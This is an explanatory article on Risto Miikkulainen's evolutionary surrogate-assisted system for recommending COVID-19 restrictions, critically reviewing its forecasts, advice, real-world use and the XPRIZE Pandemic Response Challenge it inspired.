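# Risto Miikkulainen's COVID-19 intervention prescriptions and Project Resilience

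## How does the system turn predictions into policy recommendations?

In May 2020, a team under the computer scientist Risto Miikkulainen released an AI system that recommends which COVID-19 restrictions a government should impose and how strict each should be. Restrictions such as closing schools or limiting gatherings are called non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) because they fight an epidemic without drugs or vaccines. The system became the basis of the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, a 2020–21 competition. Project Resilience, an initiative begun under the United Nations' telecommunication agency (ITU), later applied the same method to land use.

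According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), Miikkulainen has been a professor of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin since 2002 and is also vice president of AI research at Cognizant, an IT and consulting company. His five co-authors on the first COVID-19 paper all gave Cognizant as their affiliation.

In spring 2020, governments had little experience to guide them and responded in very different ways. Most available models predicted how many cases there would be in a few weeks, given the measures in force. Governments also had to decide which measures to adopt, given the cases. They could use a forecasting model to do this by hand, drawing up a plan, running the model on it and then trying another plan. *From Prediction to Prescription* (2020), by Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues, argues that people can test only a few plans this way, and only plans that somebody has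 thought of. The eight measures in the paper's data, each with three to five levels, allow 43,200 combinations for a single day.

### Evolutionary Surrogate-assisted Prescription

The team had already developed a method for this kind of problem, Evolutionary Surrogate-assisted Prescription (ESP), with business decisions in mind. ESP trains a model to predict the results of decisions, then evolves decision policies using that model's predictions. *Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription* (Francon, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) describes the method in terms of contexts, actions and outcomes. In its medical example, the context C is a description of a patient, the actions A are medications, and the outcomes O are health, side effects and costs. For COVID-19, the context is the recent course of the epidemic in a country, the actions are NPIs, and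 the outcomes are future cases and the cost of the measures.

ESP uses two models. The Predictor estimates the outcome of given actions in a given context:

P_d(C, A) = O

The Prescriptor, usually a neural network, takes a context and outputs recommended actions:

P_s(C) = A

The Predictor is easier to build than the Prescriptor because historical records show what governments did and what followed. A standard learning algorithm can compare each estimate with the true outcome and adjust the model to shrink the error. The designers can't train the Prescriptor this way, because no record shows what the best action would have been. Instead, they use neuroevolution, which finds neural networks through repeated selection, recombination and mutation. They generate many candidate Prescriptors, score each one, and build new candidates from the best. They can't score candidates on real populations,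 since bad ones would kill people and a country can follow only one policy at a time, so they use the Predictor as a surrogate, a model that stands in for the real world when testing policies.

The whole procedure is a loop.

1. Fit a Predictor to the historical record.
2. Use that Predictor as the surrogate while evolving Prescriptors.
3. Put the strongest Prescriptor to work on real decisions.
4. Record what happens and enlarge the training set with it.
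5. Go back to the first step.

Miikkulainen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was "currently no Step 3" in the loop for COVID-19, because the system was not yet part of anyone's decision making. New data still came in every day, but from measures that governments had chosen for their own reasons. Step 3 would supply evidence about the policies that the Prescriptor favors, which is where the Predictor most needs to be accurate. An earlier project on growing plants indoors, which used some of the same components, did have such a check. According to Miikkulainen's course slides at the University of Texas at Austin, the surrogate scored millions of growing recipes and the researchers planted hundreds of them.

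The benchmark results in the 2020 origin paper also come from a closed loop. Francon and colleagues tested ESP on a synthetic problem with a known best answer, on balancing a pole on a moving cart, and on the video game Flappy Bird. In the synthetic problem, ESP found the right policy after about 75 trials, while PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, took more than 3,000 to reach a good approximation. *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, a draft textbook chapter, attributes the speed partly to repeated retraining. A Prescriptor that survived many rounds had done well against many versions of the Predictor, which together were more accurate than any single version. The COVID-19 preprint describes evolution against one trained Predictor, so that benefit may not carry over.

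*Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) applies ESP to water networks, and in that work the researchers do keep retraining the surrogate, using both the initial data and new data from the best candidates.

### The COVID-19 Predictor

The team trained a neural network on past data to serve as the surrogate. It chose this over a conventional epidemic model, which divides a population into groups (susceptible, exposed, infected, recovered) and calculates the flow from one group to the next. The parameters of conventional models were hard to set for hundreds of places and for every combination of measures, and the models ran too slowly to score large numbers of candidates. The researchers call their neural network a phenomenological model, meaning that it reproduces the statistical pattern linking measures to cases without representing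 how infection spreads.

The data came from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker (the Oxford tracker), a dataset of daily government measures and case counts for most countries. In late April 2020, its compilers had increased the number of closure and containment measures it covered from six to eight. Each measure has a stringency, a number from 0 to at most 4 that indicates how strict it is.

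| NPI | Highest level | What the highest level means |
|---|---|---|
| School closing | 3 | Closure of all levels of schooling |
| Workplace closing | 3 | Closure of all but essential workplaces |
| Public events | 2 | Compulsory cancellation |
| Gatherings | 4 | A limit of 10 people or fewer |
| Public transport | 2 | Closure, or a ban on use by most citizens |
| Stay-at-home rules | 3 | No leaving the house, with minimal exceptions |
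| Internal movement | 2 | Restrictions in force |
| International travel | 4 | A ban on all arrivals, or total border closure |

The Predictor estimates one number for each day, R, which is essentially the factor by which the seven-day average of new cases changes from one day to the next. (This is a different quantity from the epidemiologists' reproduction number, which counts the people whom each infected person goes on to infect.) Above 1, cases grow; below 1, they shrink. The inputs are the last 21 days of R and the last 21 days of stringency for all eight NPIs. Two LSTM networks, a type of recurrent neural network suited to sequences, process these inputs separately, and a simple formula combines the results:

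R = (1 − g)h

Here h represents the epidemic's own growth and depends on past values of R. The other term, g, depends on the NPIs and is the share of that growth they remove, between 0 and 1.

Predicted cases are very sensitive to g, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose h = 1.2, so that cases would grow by 20 percent a day without any measures. If the measures in force give g = 0.25, then R = 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9, and 1,000 daily cases fall to about 229 in 14 days. If the government relaxes the measures so that g = 0.1, then R = 1.08, and daily cases instead rise to about 2,937. The 0.15 difference in g changes the result by a factor of nearly 13, and an error of that size in estimating g would change the prediction by as much.

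The illustration ignores immunity and holds h fixed. The real Predictor also multiplies R by the share of the population with no recorded infection, which assumes that nobody catches the disease twice. It recalculates h every day, using its latest estimate of R as part of the next day's input, so a model trained to predict one day ahead can produce a 180-day forecast.

The team also assumed that stricter measures can never reduce g, and enforced this by keeping every adjustable parameter in the g network at zero or above, apart from a single bias term. There is a good case for this constraint with only a few months of data, because governments tend to tighten restrictions when cases are rising, and an unconstrained network could easily learn from this that closures cause infections. However, the constraint also prevents the Predictor from representing a measure that increases infections.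 For example, if closing the buses packed commuters into shared cars, g would still stay level or go up.

### Evolving the Prescriptors

Each Prescriptor is a very small network with 21 inputs (the last 21 daily values of R), one hidden layer of 32 units, and eight outputs, one for each NPI. The software scales and rounds the outputs to the permitted levels. Evolution directly adjusts the network's 968 weights and biases. Because R is the only input, a given Prescriptor produces the same recommendations for any two countries with the same recent values of R, even if their hospitals, age structures or daily case numbers differ.

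A run starts with 250 networks whose weights are random. To score one of them, the software takes a country's recent data and lets the Prescriptor set the measures for the day. The Predictor estimates the cases that follow, the estimate goes back in as input, and the cycle repeats for 180 simulated days. The software does this for the 20 countries with the most deaths at the time, from the United States to Switzerland, and averages two things over all those days and countries:

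- the predicted number of new cases
- the summed stringency of the eight NPIs, which can range from 0 to 23 and serves as the measure of cost

The team used evolution to lower both. Because the goals conflict, the candidates have no single ranking from best to worst, so the team used NSGA-II, a standard algorithm for selection under several goals. One candidate outranks another only if it is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. Among candidates tied by this rule, NSGA-II favors those with few close neighbors, which keeps the population spread across different trade-offs.

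The top 6 percent, or 15 networks, pass unchanged into the next generation. The rest are offspring of parents from the top 20 percent. Each child inherits each weight from one of its two parents at random. Each weight then has a 20 percent chance of mutation, which multiplies it by a random factor close to 1.

The run takes 110 generations, or about 72 hours on a single machine, and produces a Pareto front, the set of solutions that cannot be improved on one goal without doing worse on the other. The Prescriptor at one end of the front imposes nearly every intervention at full strength, and the one at the other end lifts nearly all of them. The team's online demo arranged 20 Prescriptors from the front along a slider between these extremes.

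A run of this size covers at most 27,500 candidates. Scoring them all for 180 days in 20 countries takes close to 100 million one-day predictions, so the system needs a fast surrogate.

These settings come from the preprint, which the team first posted in May 2020. The team published a later version in *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation* in 2021. *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, which cites the 2021 version, describes a revised design, with a Prescriptor that also receives the past 21 days of NPIs and a scoring period of 90 days instead of 180. It also describes daily retraining of both models from May 2020 through December 2022.

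### Who decides what

"Humans are still in charge," Miikkulainen told a reporter for IEEE Spectrum's *Can Computer Models Select the Best Public Health Interventions for COVID-19?* during the XPRIZE competition. In his view, people decide what they want, and AI offers them the best ways to get it. He also suggested that people may one day consider it "irresponsible not to use AI for making these policies". The project's web page, Evolution.ml's *Optimizing COVID-19 Interventions*, describes the system as a way to empower decision makers, not replace them.

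Whoever moves the slider chooses how much cases matter relative to total stringency, but the designers have already made several other choices. They picked the eight measures, so a Prescriptor cannot recommend masks, better ventilation or outdoor classes, an omission the team pointed out. They chose to minimize cases rather than deaths or pressure on hospitals. One step of stringency counts the same whether it applies to schools or airports, which the team acknowledged is only a rough stand-in for economic damage. A government that would give up a great deal to keep its schools open therefore cannot express that preference with the slider. And because the first goal is an average number of cases, with no mention of adjusting for population, a large outbreak in one country can outweigh several small ones elsewhere.

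The Prescriptors on the front are the best that evolution found, but only as scored by the Predictor. In a 2020 entry for an award for human-competitive results, Miikkulainen and colleagues wrote that the evolved strategies were better than those people had designed, citing tests of what would have happened in past situations. The Predictor also supplied the outcomes in those tests. Because evolution had selected the Prescriptors for scoring well on the Predictor, their good scores are weak evidence that they would have done better than the governments concerned.

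One way the team tried to give officials reason to trust the advice was to estimate the uncertainty in the forecasts. Its technique, RIO, fits a second statistical model (a Gaussian process) to the Predictor's errors on past data. For each new estimate of R, RIO gives a small correction and a likely range. For a long forecast, the software draws a random value of R from that range, feeds it back in, and repeats this until the last day. It runs the whole forecast 100 times, and the demo shades the band that holds the middle half of the results.

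In a 2020 test, ranges meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so 92.9 percent of the time, and the 90 percent ranges did so 89.9 percent of the time. Those are good figures, but the test was easy. The researchers started from the 30 most affected countries, kept the 17 where the Predictor was already most accurate, and drew the test days at random from the same months as the training days. They also tested only single-day estimates, so the results give little indication of how reliable the ranges are for a six-month forecast. The evolutionary process did not use the ranges in 2020, but the researchers planned to use them later to make safer recommendations.

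The preprint also describes a "scratchpad" for editing plans as future work. ITU's *Pandemic Resilience Use Case*, a set of the team's slides, shows it in the later demo. The user starts from the AI's recommendations, the current measures, every measure at its maximum, or no measures, then changes whatever seems wrong and gets a new forecast. This partly answers the complaint about the slider, because the government with the strong view on schools can now open them and see the predicted result. That result still comes from the Predictor, however. *EVOTER* (2022), a paper on making such systems explainable, acknowledges that this kind of explanation is limited. A user who asks why the system recommends a decision is told what outcomes the Predictor forecasts for it.

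*EVOTER* mainly proposes evolving sets of explicit rules in place of neural networks. In its experiments the rule sets performed about as well as black-box models, and people may be able to edit them by hand to remove a bias or add a constraint. Officials might still struggle to understand them. The ITU slides print a set of about forty rules for COVID-19, and one of the shortest recommends closing workplaces, at a strength of 0.92, whenever 0.07 times input 12 is less than 0.16 times input 6. Anyone can check that arithmetic, but an epidemiologist would not recognize it as a reason to close workplaces. Several of the longer rules, on stay-at-home orders, include both a condition and its exact opposite. If a rule applies only when all its conditions hold, those rules can never apply.

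## What did it recommend for COVID-19, and did the advice hold up?

Every Prescriptor's score comes from the Predictor's forecasts, so the advice can be trusted only if the forecasts can. To test the forecasts, Miikkulainen and colleagues trained the Predictor on data up to May 6, 2020, and forecast new cases from May 7 to May 20 in the 20 countries with the most cases. For each country, they divided the gap between the forecast total and the actual total by the actual total, then averaged the results. They did the same for four standard machine learning methods.

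| Method | Error in the 14-day total | Error in next-day R |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 0.42 | 0.510 |
| Linear regression | 0.64 | 0.902 |
| Support vector regression | 0.71 | 0.520 |
| Random forest | 0.95 | 0.512 |
| Simple neural network | 2.47 | 0.769 |

An error of 0.42 means that the two-week total was off by 42 percent in the average country. The Predictor's result was the best of the five, but its lead over linear regression is smaller when the errors are added up in cases across the 20 countries, at about 154,000 for the Predictor and 176,000 for linear regression. Random forests matched the Predictor one day ahead but had more than twice its error over two weeks, because each day's estimate feeds into the next and errors build up.

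The team ran the four rival methods on their default settings. It did not compare the Predictor with an epidemiological model or with the simple guess that cases would continue at their current level. The test therefore shows that the Predictor beat off-the-shelf software, but not that it beat the forecasts governments already had.

It also covered only 14 days, while the Prescriptors' scores came from 180-day forecasts. The team judged the longer forecasts by whether they looked sensible. In these forecasts, cases fell to zero under strict measures, and without measures they rose sharply and then declined as people became immune. The designers had built part of this behavior into the formula.

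### The advice of May 2020

For May 18, 2020, a Prescriptor from the middle of the Pareto front recommended that Italy lift most restrictions but keep schools and workplaces closed. Under another Prescriptor's plan to open workplaces completely, the forecast showed cases rising again. The Prescriptors the team picked for the United States and Iran kept limits on schools, workplaces and public events. For Brazil, where the epidemic was still growing fast, the team picked one that allowed only a little more freedom than a full lockdown.

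The team concluded from this pattern that governments should keep school and workplace limits longest. It reasoned that people spend hours together indoors in these places, whereas contacts at gatherings or while traveling are often brief or outdoors. This is plausible, but the explanation came from the researchers, not the Predictor, which had no data on how long people spent together or whether they were indoors.

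The other recommendation was to alternate restrictions. One Prescriptor advised the United States to switch between weeks of open workplaces and weeks of partial closure. The team called such solutions creative and surprising, and took them as a hint that part-time opening might work, for instance with fewer school days per week. The alternation may also have arisen because stringency comes in whole numbers. A Prescriptor that alternates between levels 1 and 2 gets an average of 1.5, which no single setting provides. The preprint cites a modeling study in support of alternation but no country that had tried it, so the Predictor was probably forecasting well outside its training data.

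The team called the system a proof of concept and wrote that it could not yet reliably recommend when a particular country should lift a particular measure. The forecasts were least certain for the lightest restrictions, because few countries had reached that stage.

### Replaying March 2020

The researchers also ran the system on past dates to see what it would have advised. On March 16, 2020, the British government was only recommending that people work from home and cancel public events. Lockdown began on March 24, according to the preprint. One Prescriptor would have closed schools on March 16, and the Predictor forecast far fewer cases as a result, even without a full lockdown. Nobody can check that forecast, because Britain did not close its schools that day. The uncertainty ranges were so unreliable in this case that the team left them off the graph. The team also acknowledged that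 the exercise relied on hindsight, since no government had the trained model in March.

Italy is a better test. It was already in lockdown on March 16, and the strictest Prescriptor also recommended a lockdown, so the forecast can be compared with what happened. The Predictor forecast far fewer cases than Italy had. The team suggested that Italians may not have been following the rules closely yet, or that an older population was more susceptible. Either could be true, but if the effect of a lockdown varies this much between countries, the estimate of what closing schools would have done in Britain is also doubtful.

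In their 2020 awards entry, Miikkulainen and colleagues added that the system would have locked down the United States on February 25. They described the Predictor as highly accurate, especially early in the pandemic. But in the preprint, the team concluded that the forecasts are reliable only once an epidemic is well underway. Italy had recorded at most three cases a day until February 22, and forecasts starting from March 1 were inaccurate.

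### The later record

*Neuroevolution of Behavior* gives the team's account of the following two years and argues that the models often discovered principles a few weeks before they became widely known. Its first example is the May 2020 advice on schools and workplaces. However, the preprint had already supported that advice with reports of outbreaks in a South Korean call center and a Guangzhou restaurant, so the evidence on indoor transmission was not new.

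In September 2020, the recommendations shifted toward restricting gatherings and travel, with milder restrictions for schools. The chapter says this was because schools had become safer through distancing, ventilation, dividers and masks. This may be right, but the Oxford tracker did not record ventilation or dividers. The models could only have detected a change in the relationship between school closures and case numbers, which could have had other causes.

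The chapter's main success story is India's Delta surge in early 2021. (The figure caption misprints the year as 2020.) On February 19, cases were falling, and the Prescriptors suggested that India could lift many restrictions. By March 1, the models forecast a major surge unless the government tightened some restrictions, a forecast the researchers found hard to believe. The surge came, and India imposed stricter measures several weeks later. By then, according to the models, even a full lockdown would have been too late to prevent it.

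This was a real forecast of an event few people expected, and it is the best evidence in the system's favor, but it has weaknesses. A government that had followed the advice of February 19 would have relaxed its rules shortly before the surge. The claim that India could have avoided much of the surge by following the later advice rests on the Predictor alone. The models also produced daily forecasts for countries all over the world, but the chapter gives no count of false alarms.

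The chapter's explanation is also doubtful. It attributes the warning to Delta surges elsewhere that were already in the models' data. But Delta was first identified in India, and its large waves in other countries came later in 2021. ITU's slides date the system's Delta warnings for other countries to July. If the models learned anything about India from earlier surges, other variants probably caused those surges.

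In December 2021, the system failed to predict the Omicron surge. The team had hoped to use countries hit early to forecast what would happen in countries hit later, but this works less well the faster a variant spreads, and Omicron arrived almost everywhere at once. Older data had also become a poor guide, because by 2022 many people were vaccinated, testing and masks were more common, and fewer people kept to the restrictions. The team concluded that it should train the system on less data, and more recent data.

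### Iceland's schools

*Neuroevolution of Behavior* also states that the system informed real decisions "in a couple of cases", including the opening of Iceland's schools in fall 2021. There is outside evidence that Icelandic experts used the system, but not that it influenced this decision.

The evidence of use comes from Gudrun Aspelund, a physician at Iceland's Directorate of Health. In *COVID-19 in Iceland* (2021), she writes that a University of Iceland team advising the chief epidemiologist used "a model from Finland" during the second and third waves. The team could use it to project how the epidemic would change with mask use, limits on gatherings, or open or closed schools. She cites Cognizant's online demo for this model, so "Finland" is probably a slip prompted by Miikkulainen's Finnish background. But she wrote the article before the schools reopened and does not describe any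 decision that the projections changed.

Iceland had other links to the project. The University of Iceland reported that three members of the country's COVID-19 modeling effort had reached the final of the XPRIZE competition. XPRIZE's *Thor Aspelund* profiles the professor who led that effort. These contacts make it plausible that somebody consulted the system in August 2021.

Guðnason (2021), the chief epidemiologist, recommended no restrictions on schools in *Minnisblað sóttvarnalæknis varðandi framtíðarfyrirkomulag sóttvarna á Íslandi vegna COVID-19*, his official August 11 memo to the health minister. He also recommended general precautions and particular attention to ventilation. The memo does not mention the system or cite any other AI system or forecasting model. When schools opened, the forecast in Iceland Monitor's *Iceland’s Fourth Wave of COVID-19 Gradually Abating* (2021) came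 from the hospital's own model. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden also began that school year with in-person teaching, so Iceland might well have done the same without the system.

### A retest by competitors

The most useful outside test came from a University of Central Florida team that had entered the XPRIZE competition and ranked fifth of 336 registered teams on January 14, 2021. Eleven months later, *Predicting infections in the Covid-19 pandemic* (Zehtabian, Khodadadeh et al., 2021) compared Cognizant's Predictor with three of the team's own models. The first was a plain LSTM, a type of neural network, that processed cases and interventions together. The second added the population groups of a conventional epidemic model and numerical scores for national culture. The third kept those additions but replaced the LSTM with a transformer, a newer type of neural network.

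In the first experiment, they trained the models on data from January to July 2020 and tested them on August to December. In the second, they trained on all of 2020 and tested on January to April 2021. They measured error by adding up the daily gap between forecast and actual cases per 100,000 people, smoothed over seven days, across the whole test period.

The paper presents the results as graphs and colored maps. For the first experiment, green means a total error of up to 2,000 cases per 100,000 people, and red means 8,000 or more. Red is a very large error, averaging at least 52 cases per 100,000 people per day over those five months. A poor forecast can still be green. By Gudrun Aspelund's figures, Iceland had 5,754 diagnosed infections in 2020 in a population of roughly 364,000, or about 1,580 per 100,000, so a forecast of no cases there from August to December would have counted as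 green.

The transformer model had the lowest total error and the fewest places near the red end of the scale, but Zehtabian and colleagues concluded that accuracy over several months was "still very low" and that such models needed much more research before they could be a reliable part of policymaking. Models tuned to forecast days or weeks could become very inaccurate over months. The conventional epidemic model performed poorly by itself but helped prevent runaway errors.

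These researchers had an interest in their own designs doing well, but their verdict covers those designs too. Unexpected changes in policy don't seem to explain the errors, because, according to the paper, the plain LSTM received the actual measures for each future day. A fairer objection is that the Florida team trained each model once per experiment, while Cognizant retrained its models daily. Retraining would have corrected the starting point of each new forecast, but it would not have made a three- or six-month forecast reliable when evolution used it to score Prescriptors.

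A Predictor could get the number of cases badly wrong and still rank policies correctly. If every forecast were twice the true number, for example, the policy with the fewest cases would still come first. The ranking depends on whether the Predictor has learned how each measure affects cases.

### Did the measures cause the change in cases?

Past data are a poor guide to this because governments tightened rules when cases were rising, often imposed several measures within days of each other, and acted when frightened people were already staying at home. Zehtabian and colleagues add that local politics, public opinion and influential personalities also shaped the measures. If cases then fell, the data do not show how much of the fall came from school closures, office closures or people's own caution.

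The Predictor partly addresses this problem by taking account of the last three weeks of growth, so it can compare places where the epidemic was spreading at a similar speed. But it has no information about crowded hospitals, alarming news or voluntary changes in behavior. *Neuroevolution of Behavior* argues that countries responded differently enough for the Predictor to learn what each policy does. In 2020, Miikkulainen and colleagues also expected more and better data to improve the advice. More data would reduce random error but would not remove a bias present in every country's record.

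The rule that stricter measures can never reduce g also adds a bias, because it corrects mistakes in only one direction. If a useless measure coincides with falling cases, the Predictor can attribute the whole fall to it, but if cases are rising, the Predictor can at worst treat the measure as having no effect. The system may therefore overestimate how well measures work in general. That would fit the overly optimistic predictions for Italy's lockdown, although the team's explanations fit them as well.

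Independent research supports part of the May 2020 advice. *How Will AI Shape the Future of Pandemic Response?* (2025) summarizes a study by Haug and colleagues that estimated the effects of 6,068 interventions in 79 countries early in the pandemic. School closures, bans on gatherings and mask requirements were among the highly effective measures. These measures reduced the reproduction number by 10 to 20 percent on average, and early, coordinated action worked best. The results support the team's advice on schools and on acting early, but not its ranking of gatherings well below schools, which the system stopped doing by September 2020. Haug and colleagues also relied on records of what governments chose to do, so their study has some of the same problems with establishing cause and effect.

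### Costs and selection errors

The system had very little information about whether an effective measure was worth the disruption it caused. Closing every school adds 3 points to the summed stringency and limiting gatherings to ten people adds 4, because the Oxford tracker has that many levels for each measure. Evolution selects for the largest reduction in cases per point, so this scoring gave school closures an advantage unrelated to their effect on children's education. The same Predictor might have led to different advice if the scoring had given lost schooling a realistic weight.

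Miikkulainen and colleagues replied in the preprint that economic impact is hard to measure and that their rough approach already worked relatively well. For later work, they proposed using unemployment, consumer spending and national output, with separate measures for each country. Other researchers have since included costs in their models more directly. Saeidpour and Rohani (2022), in *Optimal non-pharmaceutical intervention policy for Covid-19 epidemic via neuroevolution algorithm*, counted human, implementation and healthcare costs. Their best policy tightened control sharply early in an epidemic. It specified how far to reduce transmission, but not which places to close. *Balancing health and socioeconomic impacts* (2025) uses the same selection algorithm as the Cognizant team but scores each plan by its estimated socioeconomic cost.

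Picking the plan with the best predicted score also tends to exaggerate its benefit, even if the Predictor is right on average. Suppose that 1,000 plans would each reduce cases by 30 percent, and that the Predictor's estimates are off by random amounts, typically about 10 percentage points. The plan with the best score would appear to reduce cases by roughly 62 percent, although it is no better than the others. Evolution can make this worse because it builds new candidates from those that scored well, including ones the Predictor overrated. Unusual policies, such as the weekly alternation of May 2020, are the most prone to this problem because the Predictor has little data on them.

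The team's uncertainty ranges could guard against this once evolution takes them into account. The team also suggested combining the Predictor with conventional epidemic models, which would make it harder for a policy to score well because of one model's quirks. But the advice described here came from a single Predictor.

It would have helped most to compare real outcomes in places that happened to adopt something close to the recommended measures with outcomes in similar places that did not. The team never did this. Calling the system a proof of concept is a fair defense of a preprint written in the first months of a pandemic, but a weaker defense of the awards entry, which claimed that the evolved strategies were better than human ones.

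### Reception

That entry was for the "Humies", an annual competition with $10,000 in prizes for automatically generated computer results that can compete with human work (Goodman, 2020, *Humies 2020 Competition Yields Spectacular Winners!*). The Humies (2020) results list the COVID-19 system among the entries but give it no medal. The gold went to a design for low-cost satellite constellations.

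Interest in the general idea has grown since then. In 2023, *Optimizing non-pharmaceutical intervention strategies against COVID-19 using artificial intelligence* noted that little work had been done on recommending plans, especially work that considered their costs. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications Across Epidemiological Stages* (2026) counts 92 publications on designing and improving public health interventions with machine learning, 85 of them about COVID-19. Reinforcement learning was the most common method, used in 37 of the publications.

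## What did the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge show?

The contest began with the Cognizant team's online demo. Miikkulainen told IEEE Spectrum that Amir Banifatemi, an executive at the prize-competition organization XPRIZE, saw the demo and thought it "would make a great XPrize". XPRIZE launched the Pandemic Response Challenge in November 2020, with $500,000 for two winning teams. Like the Cognizant team, entrants had to forecast cases and then recommend measures.

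Cognizant sponsored and helped run the contest. It also supplied the "Robo Judge" software that scored the entries, and example code that included its own Predictor. An independent panel chose the winners based on those scores and its own view of qualities such as usability and fairness. XPRIZE's *Challenge Guidelines* (2020) gave the panel the final say, but Cognizant had a lot of influence over what counted as a good entry.

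Accounts of the contest's size differ, partly because they count different things. IEEE Spectrum gives 104 registered teams from 28 countries. Pennic (2021), in *Cognizant and XPRIZE Announce Finalists For $500k COVID-19 Pandemic Response Competition*, describes these teams as semifinalists and gives 48 finalist teams from 17 countries. Meyerson, Francon and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise*, count 102 participating teams from 23 countries and do not explain the difference. The Florida team's figure of 336 registered teams probably includes teams that never completed registration, since the rules allowed only 200. Cognizant's *Phase 2*, a score sheet covering the 169 Prescriptors submitted in the final round, lists only 22 teams.

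### Phase 1: forecasts against real cases

Teams had to submit their forecasting models by December 22, 2020, and could not change them after that. Over the next three weeks, the organizers gave the models the measures in force in about 235 countries and regions, then compared the forecasts with reported cases. The contest used 12 NPIs, adding information campaigns, testing, contact tracing and face coverings to the original eight. In each region, the Robo Judge ranked teams by their total error in the seven-day average of cases per 100,000 people. A team's main score was its average rank across regions. The organizers kept the finalists' models running into February to test longer forecasts.

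This was a better test than the one in the 2020 preprint, because the models were submitted before anyone knew the outcomes. Of the two eventual winners, Valencia IA4COVID19, from Spain, had the third-best average rank, and JSI vs COVID, from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, ranked between first and fourth over two months.

However, a model can forecast cases well without capturing much about the effects of the measures. The JSI team used machine learning to adjust the parameters of a conventional epidemic model, such as the infection rate, to the measures in force. In *Optimizing non-pharmaceutical intervention strategies against COVID-19 using artificial intelligence* (2023), the team tested an improved version with parts removed. A version that kept the latest fitted parameters and ignored changes in the measures did better than one that relied on machine learning alone. The full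 model beat both, but the team wrote that the benefit of machine learning "does not appear to be huge", except when measures changed substantially. Most places change their measures little over a few weeks, so recent growth is a good guide to cases, and phase 1 barely tested how well the models captured the measures' effects.

### Phase 2: plans judged by Cognizant's Predictor

The finalists had until February 3, 2021, to submit Prescriptors. Each team could offer up to ten plans per region, covering different trade-offs between cases and stringency over as many as 90 days.

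The contest improved on the original system by giving each measure in each region a weight, so that a government could, for example, treat school closures as especially costly. The organizers scored Prescriptors on three sets of random weights and averaged the results, then ran a separate test with equal weights. The scoring tested whether Prescriptors could respond to a government's preferences, but the weights were not estimates of what any measure costs.

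A Prescriptor's main score was the number of rivals it beat on both cases and weighted stringency. No government carried out the prescriptions, so the case numbers had to come from a model. XPRIZE and IEEE Spectrum both described a plan to build that model from the best phase 1 entries, and the rules also called for including Cognizant's reference model.

The organizers apparently dropped this plan. Lozano, Garibo-i-Orts and colleagues write in *Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19*, a 2022 summary of Valencia's entry, that the organizers' baseline model estimated the cases for every team. The JSI team identifies the phase 2 model as the one Cognizant had published before the competition. Meyerson and colleagues, who work at Cognizant, also describe the contest's model as the Predictor from the earlier research. Since both winners and the sponsor agree, there is little doubt that the organizers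 used Cognizant's own Predictor to judge the second phase.

Cognizant's Predictor was also less accurate than the winners' models, by the winners' own measurements. Over three weeks, Valencia's average error per 100,000 people was 126, compared with 158 for the Predictor. Over 180 days, it was 804, compared with 935. In the JSI team's 2023 test, which covered 9,700 combinations of place and period, the Predictor's error on day 70 was 5.9 times that of the improved JSI model. Competitors ran both comparisons, but the Florida team's retest also found that better forecasts were possible.

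The contest used real cases to find better forecasters, but judged policies with Cognizant's older Predictor model. Using the same model for every team made the comparison consistent, but it also meant that a team could win by learning how the Predictor behaved, whether or not real epidemics behaved the same way.

### How Valencia won

Cognizant (2021) announced the two winners on March 9, 2021. They split the prize money equally, but the judges placed Valencia first. The detailed scores are public, but Cognizant's *The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge* explains that the published versions hide the teams' names, so outsiders cannot tell how much Valencia's win depended on its scores and how much on the judges' opinions.

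Valencia's forecasting model kept the two-part structure of Cognizant's Predictor. The main change was to group places with similar epidemic curves and train separate models for groups that the general model did not fit well.

Its Prescriptor was quite different from Cognizant's. The 12 measures allow 7,776,000 combinations for a single day. The team tried thousands of them on Cognizant's Predictor and noticed that a given combination, if kept in force long enough, led to the same value of R in every country. The team could therefore test a combination once and use the result everywhere. It built a table of 54,652 combinations and looked up those with the best trade-offs. A second method switched on measures in order of their estimated effect divided by their cost. The software then arranged the best combinations into plans, with each combination lasting at least 14 days.

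The Valencia team called the shared value of R the "Rn synchronization principle" and hoped to prove it mathematically. But it found the pattern by running Cognizant's Predictor, whose only information about a country is its recent growth and measures. Once two countries' different histories have faded from those inputs, the Predictor makes the same predictions for both under the same measures. Real countries differ in housing, age, climate and willingness to follow rules, so the principle probably describes the Predictor rather than real epidemics. Using it was fair, since the organizers gave every team that model to work with, but the shortcut would have been much less useful in a real epidemic.

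Valencia IA4COVID's *Qualitative Phase 2 Document* also reports that the team tried neuroevolution, the technique the contest was meant to showcase. The other two methods beat every solution it found, so the team left it out. As a result, the first-place entry in a contest based on ESP did not evolve its Prescriptor. The trial of neuroevolution was weak, though, because it used a setting of only ten networks, compared with Cognizant's 250.

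### Valencia's work with its government

The Valencia team had unusually close links to policymakers. According to *Open Data Science Task Force against COVID-19* (Conejero, 2021), the regional government had set up a data science task force when the pandemic reached Spain. Conejero coordinated the team with Nuria Oliver, who held a post in the regional president's office. The team also surveyed the public on the effects of restrictions. The survey received more than 500,000 answers, and the team says the government used it extensively.

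Lozano and colleagues write that they shared forecasts with the region's president during the third wave, from December 2020 to February 2021, and that the forecasts were very accurate and provided valuable input. They give no error figures for the region and do not name any decision that the forecasts changed. XPRIZE makes a stronger claim, that the team helped officials "implement an effective response", but also gives no details.

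In early 2021, the team wrote that the government planned to use the Prescriptor as a key tool, but the 2022 summary still lists developing it within the government as future work. The record therefore indicates that the government used the Valencia team's forecasts and survey, but not that it used the team's policy recommendations.

### What the Slovenian team did next

In its 2023 study, the JSI team scored plans with its own forecasting model, so it no longer depended on Cognizant's Predictor. It also replaced summed stringency with estimated costs. It used published studies to estimate the economic cost of fully closing workplaces at 22 percent of GDP while the closure lasted, compared with 3.9 percent for closing schools and 0.03 percent for masks. It based the social costs on an expert ranking. The team then evolved the plans themselves, rather than neural networks that produce plans,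 and allowed changes every 14 days.

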